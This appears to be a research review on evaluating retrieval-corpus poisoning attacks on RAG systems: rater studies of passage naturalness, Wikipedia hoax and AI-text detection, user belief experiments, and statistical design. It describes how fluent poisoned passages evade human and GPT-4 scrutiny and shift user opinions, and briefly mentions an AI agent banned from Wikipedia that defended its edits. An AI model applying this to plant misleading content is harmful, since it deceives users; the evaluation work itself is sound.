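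Experimenters can easily miss this because the usual test corpus is the English Wikipedia of December 2018, from before language models could write passable encyclopedia entries. When a model writes the poisoned passages and people wrote all the benign ones, a reader can do well just by recognising the model's style. For example, a reader who flags 70% of machine-written passages and 10% of human-written ones, with no idea which claims are true, would have a d′ of 1.8 on this test. The same reader's d′ would be 0 if the benign passages were machine-written too.

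## Whether a passage fits its source

Readers who can't judge a passage by its style can still use its source as evidence. A Wikipedia paragraph has references and an edit history, and a forum post has an author with earlier posts. Source plausibility depends on such details, but most studies don't show them to raters.

### Five things to check

| Part | Can a rater judge it from the passage alone? | What else the rater needs |
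|---|---|---|
| Style and format | Largely, if told which site it comes from | Other pages from the same site |
| Citations | Only whether there are any | The cited sources |
| Linked pages | No | The pages it links to and those that mention it |
| Author or account | No, apart from a byline | The account's age and earlier contributions |
| Date | Only if something in the text is out of place for a known date | The publication date and edit history |

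The citation row combines three checks: whether the passage cites anything, whether the cited source exists, and whether that source supports the sentence. Checking for support takes by far the most work.

A rater could spot the false entry on Carrow Point from a linked page, such as a list of lighthouses in the same encyclopedia that gave it 148 steps. Dates can also reveal a false passage. Many studies use a Wikipedia snapshot from December 2018, which can't contain a genuine reference to a tax rule from 2024, but raters would notice this only if the researchers had told them the snapshot's date.

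### Judging a paragraph without its page

The three volunteer editors in Qian's reviewer study independently judged 50 Wikipedia-style paragraphs from each of three attacks. They rated 78% of Qian's fluent hybrids as likely to survive new-page patrol, in which experienced editors check new articles, compared with 34% of Zou and colleagues' passages and 12% of Zhong and colleagues' word strings. Agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, but word strings are easy to agree on, and Qian doesn't give a separate kappa for the hybrids.

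The study had no benign passages to compare with the hybrids, 78% of which passed. If the volunteers would have passed 95% of real Wikipedia paragraphs, they noticed something wrong with a good many hybrids, but if they would have passed 80%, they noticed almost nothing. Oddly, 12% of the word strings also passed, which may simply be the share of careless or generous answers.

Qian calls the results suggestive because the sample was small and the volunteers may not resemble active patrollers. The study left out page and account history, community norms, and later moderation, so the volunteers could judge little except style and format.

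The volunteers may have judged even those much as other readers did. They expected 22%, 66% and 88% of the three kinds of passage to fail, while the annotators in Qian's main study flagged 15%, 57% and 83%. The two studies used different questions and cut-offs, but the similar pattern suggests that the volunteers were mostly reacting to how well the text read.

The hybrids also had an advantage in this test, because those made from Wikipedia passages start out in Wikipedia's style. But a patroller who searched for a few of the sentences would probably find the article they came from, and a near-copy of an existing article is suspicious whatever it claims.

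### A naturalness score that leaves out the source

RAG systems show users the documents behind an answer and where they came from, so a document that looks absurd could make users doubt the answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The RAG Paradox* that a document's naturalness and credibility matter as well as whether it is retrieved. In their preliminary test, ChatGPT and Perplexity both used content from a profile of a person who doesn't exist.

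Their attack, PARADOX, is among those GPT-5 mini ranked in the MIRAGE study. To measure naturalness, they picked one of the five poisoned documents for each question at random and had GPT-4 score it from 1 to 5. GPT-4 saw only the question and the document. They prompted it to look for signs that someone had manipulated the document to rank well in search, and to consider whether the text stood on its own instead of circling around the question and whether it read like plausible informative writing. The table gives the average scores on three sets of questions, including MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

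| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARADOX | 4.78 | 4.79 | 4.91 |
| Zou and colleagues | 4.30 | 3.79 | 2.83 |
| HotFlip (word replacement) | 2.22 | 2.20 | 1.23 |
| Vec2Text (text rebuilt from vectors) | 1.12 | 1.08 | 2.48 |

Choi and colleagues say their method considers user trust, but no users took part in the study. They infer from the scores that the documents are less likely to arouse suspicion. The paper reports no human ratings of the documents, no measure of trust, and no scores for benign documents.

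The score also can't measure whether a passage fits its source, because the prompt doesn't specify one. Choi and colleagues told GPT-4 not to penalise a document merely for repeating the question, since a Reddit post might naturally open with the same words. That exception makes sense for Reddit, but the same opening would look strange in an encyclopedia. On MedQA, where a question can be a whole patient history, the copied question at the start of Zou and colleagues' passages probably explains much of the passages' low score.

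The published examples show that the judge could be lenient. One PARADOX document scored 5 even though it says that new clinical guidelines confirm the likely pathogen "in this case". The phrase refers to a patient in an exam question, so it makes no sense in a medical reference work. Another document, on *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, calls Lysander, a man, Hermia's sister and contains the stray words "he aint he is my brother". GPT-4 pointed out the stray words but still gave the document a 4.

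A third document names the wrong artery as the body's main one. It scored 1, partly because GPT-4 detected the error. The score therefore reflects factual accuracy as well as naturalness, but only when the judge can detect the errors.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's scores can be subjective and inconsistent. They add that using the same criteria for every field may be unfair to those such as law and medicine, where legitimate texts often focus closely on one question.

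### What page histories reveal about hoaxes

Wikipedia's moderators can check everything in the first table, and the site has records of the results. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. These were whole articles about things that don't exist, such as Balboa Creole French, supposedly the language of an island in California.

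Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. About 1% lasted more than a year. A hoax that got through the first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. One hoax, about an invented war called the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years. The real survival times must be somewhat longer, because the data include only hoaxes that someone found.

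Kumar and colleagues counted 2,692 hoaxes that patrollers missed and 12,901 that they caught, so about 17% got past them. That is far below the 78% that Qian's volunteers expected for the fluent hybrids. The comparison is unfair because many real hoaxes are crude jokes. Patrollers can also search the web and look at who created the page.

To find out which cues matter, Kumar and colleagues compared 301 successful hoaxes with equal numbers of three other kinds of article, including failed hoaxes and wrongly flagged articles. Successful hoaxes had lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day, while failed hoaxes had not got past patrol. Wrongly flagged articles were real ones that an editor had suspected of being hoaxes and the community then cleared.

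| Cue | Ordinary articles | Wrongly flagged articles | Successful hoaxes | Failed hoaxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text as a share of the page's source code (mean) | 58% | 81% | 71% | 92% |
| Links to other articles per 100 words (median) | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Title already appeared in another article | about 60% | about 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Creator had registered within the past hour | 3% | 25% | 25% | 60% |

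The first two rows concern format. A page's source code contains plain text as well as links, references, images and layout, so a page with a high share of plain text looks less like a typical Wikipedia article. On both measures, the successful hoaxes look more like ordinary articles than the wrongly flagged articles do, so editors who judged by format would suspect the wrong pages.

Only the third row groups the two kinds of real article together. Other articles often mention a real place or person before anyone writes a page about it. The timing of the first mention also helps identify hoaxes. It appeared less than an hour before the article itself for 24% of successful hoaxes, compared with under 5% of ordinary articles. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the hoaxers added many of these mentions themselves.

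Account age helps identify hoaxes, but relying on it can be unfair to newcomers. Successful hoaxes were about eight times as likely as ordinary articles to come from an account less than an hour old. But if 1 in 100 new articles were successful hoaxes, only about 1 in 13 articles from accounts that new would be a successful hoax. The wrongly flagged articles came from new accounts as often as the successful hoaxes did.

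Kumar and colleagues then tested how well people spot hoaxes without this background. They paired 64 successful hoaxes with 64 real articles in 320 combinations and matched the two groups on length, links and other visible features. Paid online workers saw each pair side by side and, without searching the web, chose the article they thought was the hoax. They were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This corresponds to a signal detection d′ of about 0.6.

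A classifier that also used account history, earlier mentions and the links between related articles was right 86% of the time on the same pairs. With only the visible features, it was right 47% of the time, no better than guessing, which is what the matching was meant to achieve. People therefore did better than the classifier when neither had the page's background, presumably because they understood what the articles were about. The experiment doesn't show how well people would do if they could see the account history.

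The workers tended to suspect shorter articles with fewer links, although the hoaxes in these pairs were usually the longer ones. They identified an invented Malaysian television channel as a hoax only a third of the time. They often mistook a real Philippine radio station for a hoax, perhaps because its article was short and clumsily worded, describing the station as "the fruit of missions made by the Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate".

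These results apply only partly to poisoned passages. Most poisoned passages make false claims about real things, and King's Day has plenty of earlier mentions even if one sentence on its page is false. Kumar and colleagues left out false facts in otherwise correct articles because Wikipedia had no way to tag them, so the survival times don't apply to an edit that changes 148 steps to 212. The editor's history and the record of the change would still help, but a corpus cut into 100-word passages loses both unless the administrator stores each passage's page address and version with the text.

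### How Wikipedia editors find machine-written pages

Since 2024, editors have also had to deal with large amounts of machine-written text. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors placed between October 2024 and September 2026 on pages they believed contained such text. About half the tags came with a reason. The study shows what evidence the editors used, but doesn't test whether they were right.

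Much of what editors complained about was out of place in an encyclopedia, such as promotional tone, opinionated adjectives and exaggerated claims of importance. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont, many of whom described AI writing in the opposite way, as neutral, unemotional and noncommittal. The researchers conclude that people often react to a mismatch between a text and its setting rather than to a fixed set of features.

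Raters could judge the same passage differently depending on where they think it comes from. A student who imagines a chat message might flag a neutral paragraph that a Wikipedia editor would consider normal. Researchers should therefore tell raters the source and ideally show the passage in that source's layout.

The editors' complaints about promotion may also reflect real differences between pages. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that detectors set to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5 flagged over 5% of new English articles. The flagged articles were often self-promotional or one-sided.

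The reasons changed quickly. In December 2025, roughly 80% of them cited something in the text, such as its vocabulary or structure. By September 2026, fewer than 20% did, and over 80% cited an outside resource. Until April, this resource was nearly always the editors' guide Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing. From July, it was mostly a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up of suspected pages, and many reasons were only a link to the noticeboard.

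An editor who links to the noticeboard when tagging a page is relying on others having already noticed it. These tags can't count as independent judgements, especially since three people placed about 70% of all tags.

Deleting a Wikipedia page takes stronger evidence than tagging it. In August 2025, Wikipedia editors adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some machine-written articles without the usual week of discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists what qualifies: leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", citations to papers that don't exist, and citations to unrelated work, such as beetle research in an article on computer science. A rater who saw only the passage could spot a leftover phrase, and perhaps an unrelated citation if the references were included, but would have to search to find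 out that a paper doesn't exist.

The editors' guide limits this rule to the most objective signs and advises people not to rely solely on detection software or too much on their own judgement. Good citations aren't necessarily enough either. Editors banned an AI agent that later argued in a blog post that its edits "cited verifiable sources", according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*.

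### Real sources that don't support the text

Wiki Education, an organisation that trains new Wikipedia editors, published *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* in January 2026. Its staff ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 3,078 new articles written through its programmes since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, and staff compared those articles with the sources they cited.

Only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, contained invented references, which was fewer than expected. More than two thirds of the articles failed verification, which means a cited source was real and relevant but didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Checking only whether the sources exist would therefore have missed most of the faulty articles.

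A sentence that fails verification may still be true. Wiki Education gives no failure rate for the articles that Pangram didn't flag, and some of those would probably fail too, because students also misread sources without a chatbot's help. In its follow-up six months later, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), Wiki Education still used Pangram to choose text for checking and didn't treat a flag as proof.

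Most of the edits that staff removed had looked acceptable at first glance. An annotator who saw only the paragraph would have had the same first impression and could not have checked it against the source. But the full check took about half the organisation's staff a month for those 178 articles. A rating study could instead check a sample, giving raters one cited source per passage and asking whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

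## Whether readers believe the false claim

A reader can find nothing wrong with a passage's style or source and still not believe it. Studies of poisoning seldom measure belief. Qian's annotators rated how factual a passage looked, and Choi and colleagues inferred trust from GPT-4's naturalness scores. Research on misinformation and AI search offers more evidence, but most of its participants are in a different situation from someone who asks a poisoned system a question.

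### Three ways to measure belief

One method is to have readers rate a text's credibility. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) asked people how far they agreed, on a 7-point scale, that a search answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy (agreeing with "biased" presumably lowers the score). Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to a scale's items are, was above 0.87. With five items, that implies an average correlation of about 0.57 or more. The score is therefore reliable, but the five ratings may largely reflect one overall impression.

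A credibility scale also covers the whole text. Everything in the false Carrow Point entry is true except the number of steps, so a reader who rates it 6 out of 7 is mostly right. The rating doesn't show whether that reader now believes there are 212 steps or skipped the number.

A true/false question about the claim itself solves this problem and has a correct answer. But it suggests that the claim might be false, which people looking something up may not consider. It also can't separate the effect of the passage from what readers already believed. If 70% of readers call a false claim true, perhaps 65% would have done so without reading the passage.

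Researchers can instead ask for people's views before and after they read, but views also change for other reasons. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Among those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% of those whose chatbot was balanced. Without the balanced group, we might have attributed the full 59% to the disagreement.

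Readers also sometimes misunderstand what they read. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that people's beliefs moved away from the AI's position in 19.3% of trials. This happened in 75% of the trials in which they had misunderstood that position and in 13% of the rest, which implies that they misunderstood it in about a tenth of trials. An average over all trials therefore understates how persuasive a text was to those who understood it. Asking readers for their belief before they read the text can also distort the result, because someone who has just guessed the number of steps will pay unusual attention to the number in the text.

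### Discrimination and general trust

Discrimination is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It differs from general trust, the tendency to believe claims of either kind, just as skill at spotting tampering differs from readiness to suspect it. The table shows three invented readers who each judged ten true and ten false passages.

| Reader | True passages believed | False passages believed | Difference |
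|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Wary | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Well informed | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The wary reader believes far fewer false passages than the trusting reader but is no better at telling them from true ones. Both have a d′ of about 1.0, compared with 2.6 for the well-informed reader. In a study that used only false passages, the wary and well-informed readers would get the same score, even though the wary reader would also reject most true passages.

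Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. They subtract the average believability rating of false claims from that of true claims, and also report belief in true claims separately. In one test, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash rated claims from 1 to 7 while playing the part of various US adults. After a briefing on the persuasion tactics common in misinformation, its average rating for true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating for false claims didn't fall. The gap between them halved, from 0.88 to 0.44, so the briefing made the model more suspicious but worse at telling true claims from false ones.

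People also differ in general trust. Loth and colleagues sorted their participants into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings to everything, and "Believers", who gave high ones. The two groups were only moderately distinct, so the labels may describe the ends of a continuous range. The sorting was also based on each person's average ratings, which reflect general trust but not how well someone tells texts apart. Still, if one group in a small experiment happens to contain more sceptical people, the texts it reads will seem less convincing than they are.

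### Experiments with machine-written falsehoods

In an influential early experiment, reported in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 participants to judge whether tweets were true. The set included true and false tweets, some written by Twitter users and some by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Participants scored 0.92 at recognising false tweets written by people and 0.89 at recognising those written by GPT-3, according to a later summary in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

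The difference is statistically significant and supports the claim that GPT-3's disinformation was more compelling. But it is only three points, and participants recognised most of the false tweets, whether written by GPT-3 or by humans. Spitale and colleagues also found that GPT-3 could write accurate tweets that were easier to understand than human ones. If clear writing makes both true and false tweets easier to believe, part of GPT-3's advantage comes from readers trusting its tweets more in general, rather than being worse at telling true from false.

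In a more recent experiment by Guo and colleagues, 749 US adults each rated 20 claims about recent events, 13 of them false. Participants who had received no briefing rated a true claim above a false one about 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Even on topics they described as unfamiliar, they rated true claims higher than false ones, by 2.02 points among people who leaned Democratic and 1.20 among people who leaned Republican.

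These figures may overstate how well people can judge facts. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. A reader could have scored well just by disliking the model's style, as in tests that compare machine-written poisoned passages with human-written Wikipedia text.

Other participants received a full briefing that described the persuasion tactics and said that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. They rated the true claim higher about 80% of the time. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than without a briefing, which was not statistically significant, but on unfamiliar claims it was 0.42 points wider (95% interval 0.03 to 0.80). Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, so any improvement came from being better able to tell true claims from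 false ones, not from general suspicion.

The false text in both 2026 studies came from GPT-4o or older models, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* notes that few studies have examined how AI-generated misinformation affects people's thinking.

### From a false claim to a false answer

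Some of these findings should apply to poisoned passages. Readers don't believe every fluent falsehood, and their knowledge of the subject probably matters. But someone who looks up the number of steps at Carrow Point has no reason to prefer 148 to 212. A briefing on persuasion tactics wouldn't help either, because a wrong number in a neutral sentence doesn't appeal to fear or hint at a conspiracy.

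Users of a RAG system also don't choose the text, and the language model usually rewrites it before they see it, so a clumsy or hysterical passage can become one calm sentence in an answer. (Song and colleagues' reasoning scores showed a similar effect on naturalness but didn't measure belief.) Credibility ratings of a passage are therefore a poor guide to whether users will believe an answer that leaves out the features the raters reacted to.

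Users do see a system's answer, often with citations. Li and Aral studied how people respond to such answers in an experiment with 4,927 participants, using real answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. The questions covered topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. Participants trusted the same information slightly less when it appeared as an AI answer than when it appeared as ordinary search results. Adding reference links to the AI answer raised trust, and it made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented.

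Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant citations and others got random ones, taken from earlier participants' questions. Participants trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones.

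That last difference is puzzling because participants saw only a number in brackets until they moved the mouse over it, and they checked citations on fewer than a tenth of the answers. Either the few who looked rated those answers much lower, or the people who got random citations were less trusting to begin with.

### How often people check the sources

Three studies recorded how often people looked at an answer's sources. In the largest, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of web browsing by a panel of 900 US adults. In the smallest, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students ask nine AI systems set questions.

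| Study | What people were doing | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Their own Google searches | Clicking a cited source | About 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview |
| Ding and colleagues | Asking their own questions and rating trust | Using the mouse to inspect a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Judging the accuracy of answers to set questions | Hovering over or clicking a reference | At most about 22% (hovering) and 12% (clicking) |

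People checked most often when researchers had asked them to judge accuracy, and least often in ordinary use. The studies also counted different actions as checking, and hovering over a link takes less effort than opening a page. But even the students, whose task was to evaluate the answers, rarely clicked, and their satisfaction mostly stayed above 4 out of 5.

The 1% figure is probably a little low. Chapekis and colleagues counted a click only if it was the person's next step and led to one of the first three sources. They also collected the AI Overviews in April 2025, after the browsing in March, so some may have differed from what people saw. But people ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one, so many may have taken the answer and left.

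A reader who does click may still miss the poisoned source. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) looked at 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions. Of these, 327 cited nothing, and the rest cited 8.5 sources on average. If 1% of visits led to a click, and clicks were spread evenly over 8.5 sources, a poisoned source would get about one click per 850 visits. If it were among the first three sources, it would get perhaps one per 300.

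It's also unclear whether a click indicates trust or doubt. Ding and colleagues found lower trust in the answers that people checked, and they interpreted checking as a sign of doubt. In Li and Aral's experiment, people with more trust in the AI answers clicked more but spent less time on the results. A researcher who treats clicks as evidence of suspicion could therefore misclassify some of the most trusting users.

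Opening the source may not help readers detect a false claim. An invented reference doesn't exist, and a random one is about something else, but a poisoned passage exists and contains the same claim as the answer. Someone who opened the encyclopedia to check whether the lighthouse has 212 steps would find that number there. To detect the error, they would have to doubt the encyclopedia or look up the lighthouse elsewhere.

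### Answers from a poisoned system

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, tested how people respond to a poisoned system. Their attack altered documents on controversial topics so that the system's answers favoured one side. Fifty-four people used a question-answering service, 27 with the clean corpus and 27 with the poisoned one, and then gave their opinion on three topics from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour).

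| Topic | Side the attack favoured | Average after clean answers | Average after poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | For | 4.88 | 5.55 |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 |

All three differences are statistically significant and in the intended direction. They average 1.2 points, or 20% of the distance from 1 to 7, which is presumably the source of the paper's claim of a 20% shift in "user cognition". But Chen and colleagues asked for opinions only afterwards, so they measured a difference between two groups, not a change in anyone's opinion.

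The study description doesn't specify whether the researchers divided the participants into two groups at random. If they didn't, one group may have been more opposed to medical aid in dying from the start. Even random assignment could leave groups of 27 with different initial views. For genetically modified organisms, the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference between the groups of almost zero to 1.3 points.

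*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) reports a very similar study of 54 students, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. Those who got poisoned answers were more in favour of vegetarianism (0.61 compared with 0.45) and less in favour of colonising space (0.59 compared with 0.76). Again, the researchers asked for opinions only after the students had read the answers.

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved on this design in *DiscourseFlip* by randomly assigning 81 students to groups and asking for their opinions both before and after. The topics were Joe Biden and the basketball player LeBron James. After four exchanges on each topic, 52% of the students who received poisoned answers had moved in the intended direction, and the average shift was about 23%. Gong and colleagues describe opinions in the clean group as largely stable, but they don't report in the text what share of that group moved. That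 share matters because, in the chatbot study, 31% changed their minds after a balanced discussion.

The size of the shift is also hard to interpret. If the 23% is an average over everyone and the other students stayed where they were, those who moved shifted by about 2.6 points on a 7-point scale. That would be a very large change after four exchanges.

A third group of students used the poisoned system and judged whether its answers showed signs of deliberate manipulation. Gong and colleagues conclude that the attack was largely imperceptible, because only 22% of students identified its real target for Biden and 7% for James. But another 52% and 41% suspected manipulation concerning something else, which brings the total who suspected manipulation to about three quarters for Biden and about half for James. None of these students judged clean answers, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare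 with these figures.

All three studies measured opinions, and there is no correct opinion on colonising space. The answers were one-sided but not necessarily false, and an honest newspaper column might have changed readers' opinions as much. The studies therefore can't measure discrimination between true and false claims, and they don't show whether people would accept a false date, dose or number.

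### An experiment on false facts

There appears to be no published experiment in which ordinary users received false factual answers from a poisoned system while a control group received clean ones. It could work like this:

1. The researchers choose harmless factual questions that few people can answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) offers a model. Its researchers tested 30 two-option questions in advance, and people got 47% right on average, about the same as guessing. Accuracy on single questions ranged from 19% to 88%, so some would need replacing.
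2. For each question, they save the system's answer from a clean corpus and its answer from a poisoned one. Both answers have the same layout and number of citations.
3. They recruit adults from the general public. For each person and question, they choose at random which answer to show, with most answers coming from the clean corpus.
4. Participants can open the citations, and the software records which ones they open. Nobody mentions tampering.
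5. After an unrelated task, participants answer the questions themselves and say how sure they are. Only then do the researchers ask whether anything seemed wrong, and finally they give the correct answers.

Another group would answer the questions without seeing the system's answers, to show how many people would pick the false option anyway. Some participants could also answer the questions before seeing the system's answers, to test whether asking first changes the result.

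Suppose 60% of people say 148 steps after a clean answer and 55% say 212 after a poisoned one. Their general trust in the system is moderate, and their discrimination between clean and poisoned answers is close to zero. If only 5% say 212 after the clean answer, the poisoned passage has raised belief in the false number by 50 percentage points. None of the three opinion studies could measure this discrimination or the increase in belief.

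The researchers could test whether seeing the source protects people by showing the cited passage next to the answer for a random half of the participants. Comparing people who clicked on the source with those who didn't would be less reliable, because the two groups may have differed in trust from the start. Seeing the passage might make a large difference when it is an obviously unnatural string of words, but a fluent encyclopedia entry with one wrong number might even make the false answer more convincing.

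## Sample size, agreement and comparison between studies

An experiment on false facts, like any comparison of poisoned and benign passages, needs enough people and questions to detect the effect being studied. Most published comparisons of these passages are small. A small study can easily miss a real difference, which matters a lot when the goal is to show that readers can't tell the two apart.

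### A gap that just missed significance

Qian's annotators flagged 22 of 150 fluent hybrids and 11 of 150 benign passages. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.064, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. If readers in general flagged both kinds equally often, samples of this size would still show a gap at least this large about 6% of the time.

This result narrowly missed significance at the 0.05 level. It would have been significant with 23 flagged hybrids instead of 22, and a less cautious test, the uncorrected chi-squared, gives p = 0.042 for the same counts. It would be odd to draw opposite conclusions because of a single flag.

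An interval for the gap is more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. The 90% interval runs from 1.4 to 13.2 percentage points, so readers may flag the hybrids only slightly more often than benign passages, or nearly three times as often.

The study was also too small to settle the question. Statistical power, as *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) defines it, is the probability that a test gives a significant result when there is a real effect. If the true flag rates were exactly the ones Qian observed, 150 passages of each kind would give a power of only about 50%. The usual target is 80%, and this formula gives the number of passages needed of each kind:

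n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flag rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The result is 276 with the rounded rates of 14.7% and 7.3%, and 282 with the exact counts. Fisher's test is more conservative and would require about 310.

Even 310 passages of each kind may be too few, because the observed gap is a rough estimate. If readers really flag 11.3% of the hybrids instead of 14.7%, a study would need about 830 of each. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives a reason to expect smaller gaps. In human evaluations from a 2019 language-processing conference, effects tended to be smaller in larger studies, perhaps because small studies are more likely to be published if they show a large effect.

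Most of those evaluations used 100 items or fewer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a survey in which the median number of texts evaluated was 100 and only 23% of papers reported any statistical analysis of their results. The evaluations of MCARA and EMPRA used 32 texts for each attack. With 32 texts of each kind and one verdict per text, a study has 80% power to detect a gap only if it is as wide as 15% versus 45%. Adding annotators and matching each altered text with its original in the analysis both help, but probably not enough to detect a gap like Qian's.

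### Testing for equivalence

Finding no difference between poisoned passages and benign text is not enough to call them indistinguishable, because, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns, "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable".

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest gap that the researchers would consider unimportant. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, to check whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within the margin. A small study has a wide interval and will usually fail, so researchers can't pass the test by collecting too little data.

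Qian's hybrids would fail an equivalence test with a margin of 5 percentage points either way, because their interval reaches 13.2. They would pass only with a margin wider than 13.2 points, which would treat a flag rate of 20% as equivalent to 7%. So the study shows neither a significant difference nor equivalence.

If readers truly flagged both kinds at 7.3%, a study would need about 466 passages of each kind for an 80% chance of passing at ±5 points. At ±3 points it would need about 1,300.

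The table also includes equivalence tests from other fields, all on 5-point scales. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) compared people's responses to news written with and without AI. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of two systems that adjust sound.

| Comparison | Gap | 90% interval | Margin | Equivalent? |
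|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of AI-generated and human-written news | −0.01 | −0.11 to 0.09 | ±0.20 | Yes |
| Interest in future reading, AI-assisted and human-written news | 0.01 | −0.19 to 0.21 | ±0.20 | No |
| Sound quality of two systems | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.23 | ±0.25 | Yes |
| Flag rate of hybrids and benign passages | 7.3 points | 1.4 to 13.2 | ±5 points | No |

The second row has almost no gap but still fails, because the estimate isn't precise enough. In the third row the interval starts at 0.002, just above zero, so one system may really be slightly better, but by less than the researchers cared about. (By that study's margin of 0.25, Qian's hybrids would probably fail on every rating scale, however large the sample. Their average ratings were 0.49 to 0.67 points worse than those of benign passages.)

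The choice of margin can change a study's conclusion. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and also reported results for 5 and 7 points. *User Evaluation of a Multi-dimensional Statistical Dialogue System* (2019) allowed a 10-point difference in success rates, which would be far too wide for passages that readers flag 7% of the time. In *Does Summary Evaluation Survive Translation to Other Languages?* (2021), small changes to the margin greatly changed how many comparisons passed. Researchers should therefore choose the margin before they see the data.

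The closest model for poisoning research is *TextSeal* (2026), which tested whether people notice a statistical watermark hidden in machine-written text. Raters had no significant preference between marked and unmarked text (p = 0.54), and the researchers also ran an equivalence test with a 5% margin. Poisoning studies could run the same test on flag rates, though they should show each passage on its own, as readers normally see it.

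Even the largest evaluation of PRADA, the word-replacement attack, might not have shown equivalence within ±5 percentage points. Annotators judged 360 original and 360 altered documents, with three judgements per document, and called 88% of the originals and 85% of the altered documents "not attacked". The 90% interval for the difference is about −1 to 7 points if we count each document once, or about 0.6 to 5.4 if we treat all the judgements as independent. Both intervals extend above 5 points, although an analysis that matched each altered document with its original could narrow them.

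### What kappa and alpha measure

Flag rates mean little if annotators can't agree on what looks suspicious. Most agreement coefficients, including Fleiss' kappa, have this form:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is calculated from an assumption rather than observed. The assumption is about how raters would choose labels if they had no real basis for agreeing. Fleiss' kappa assumes they would pick at random, in the same proportions as in the full set of ratings.

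Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. It can give large disagreements more weight than small ones. For example, if two annotators rate a passage's suspiciousness from 1 to 5, ratings of 1 and 5 can count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

| Passage | Annotator A | Annotator B | Same rating? | Squared difference |
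|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | No | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | No | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | Yes | 0 |

The annotators gave the same rating to half the passages. The eight ratings are three 1s, one 2, one 4 and three 5s, so chance agreement is (3/8)² + (1/8)² + (1/8)² + (3/8)², or 0.31. Kappa is then (0.5 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31), or about 0.27.

Alpha compares the average squared difference between ratings of the same passage, which is 0.5, with the average for two ratings drawn at random from the eight, which is 7.43. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.5/7.43, or 0.93. The annotators clearly agree about which passages look suspicious, but kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. For yes/no judgements the two coefficients are nearly identical.

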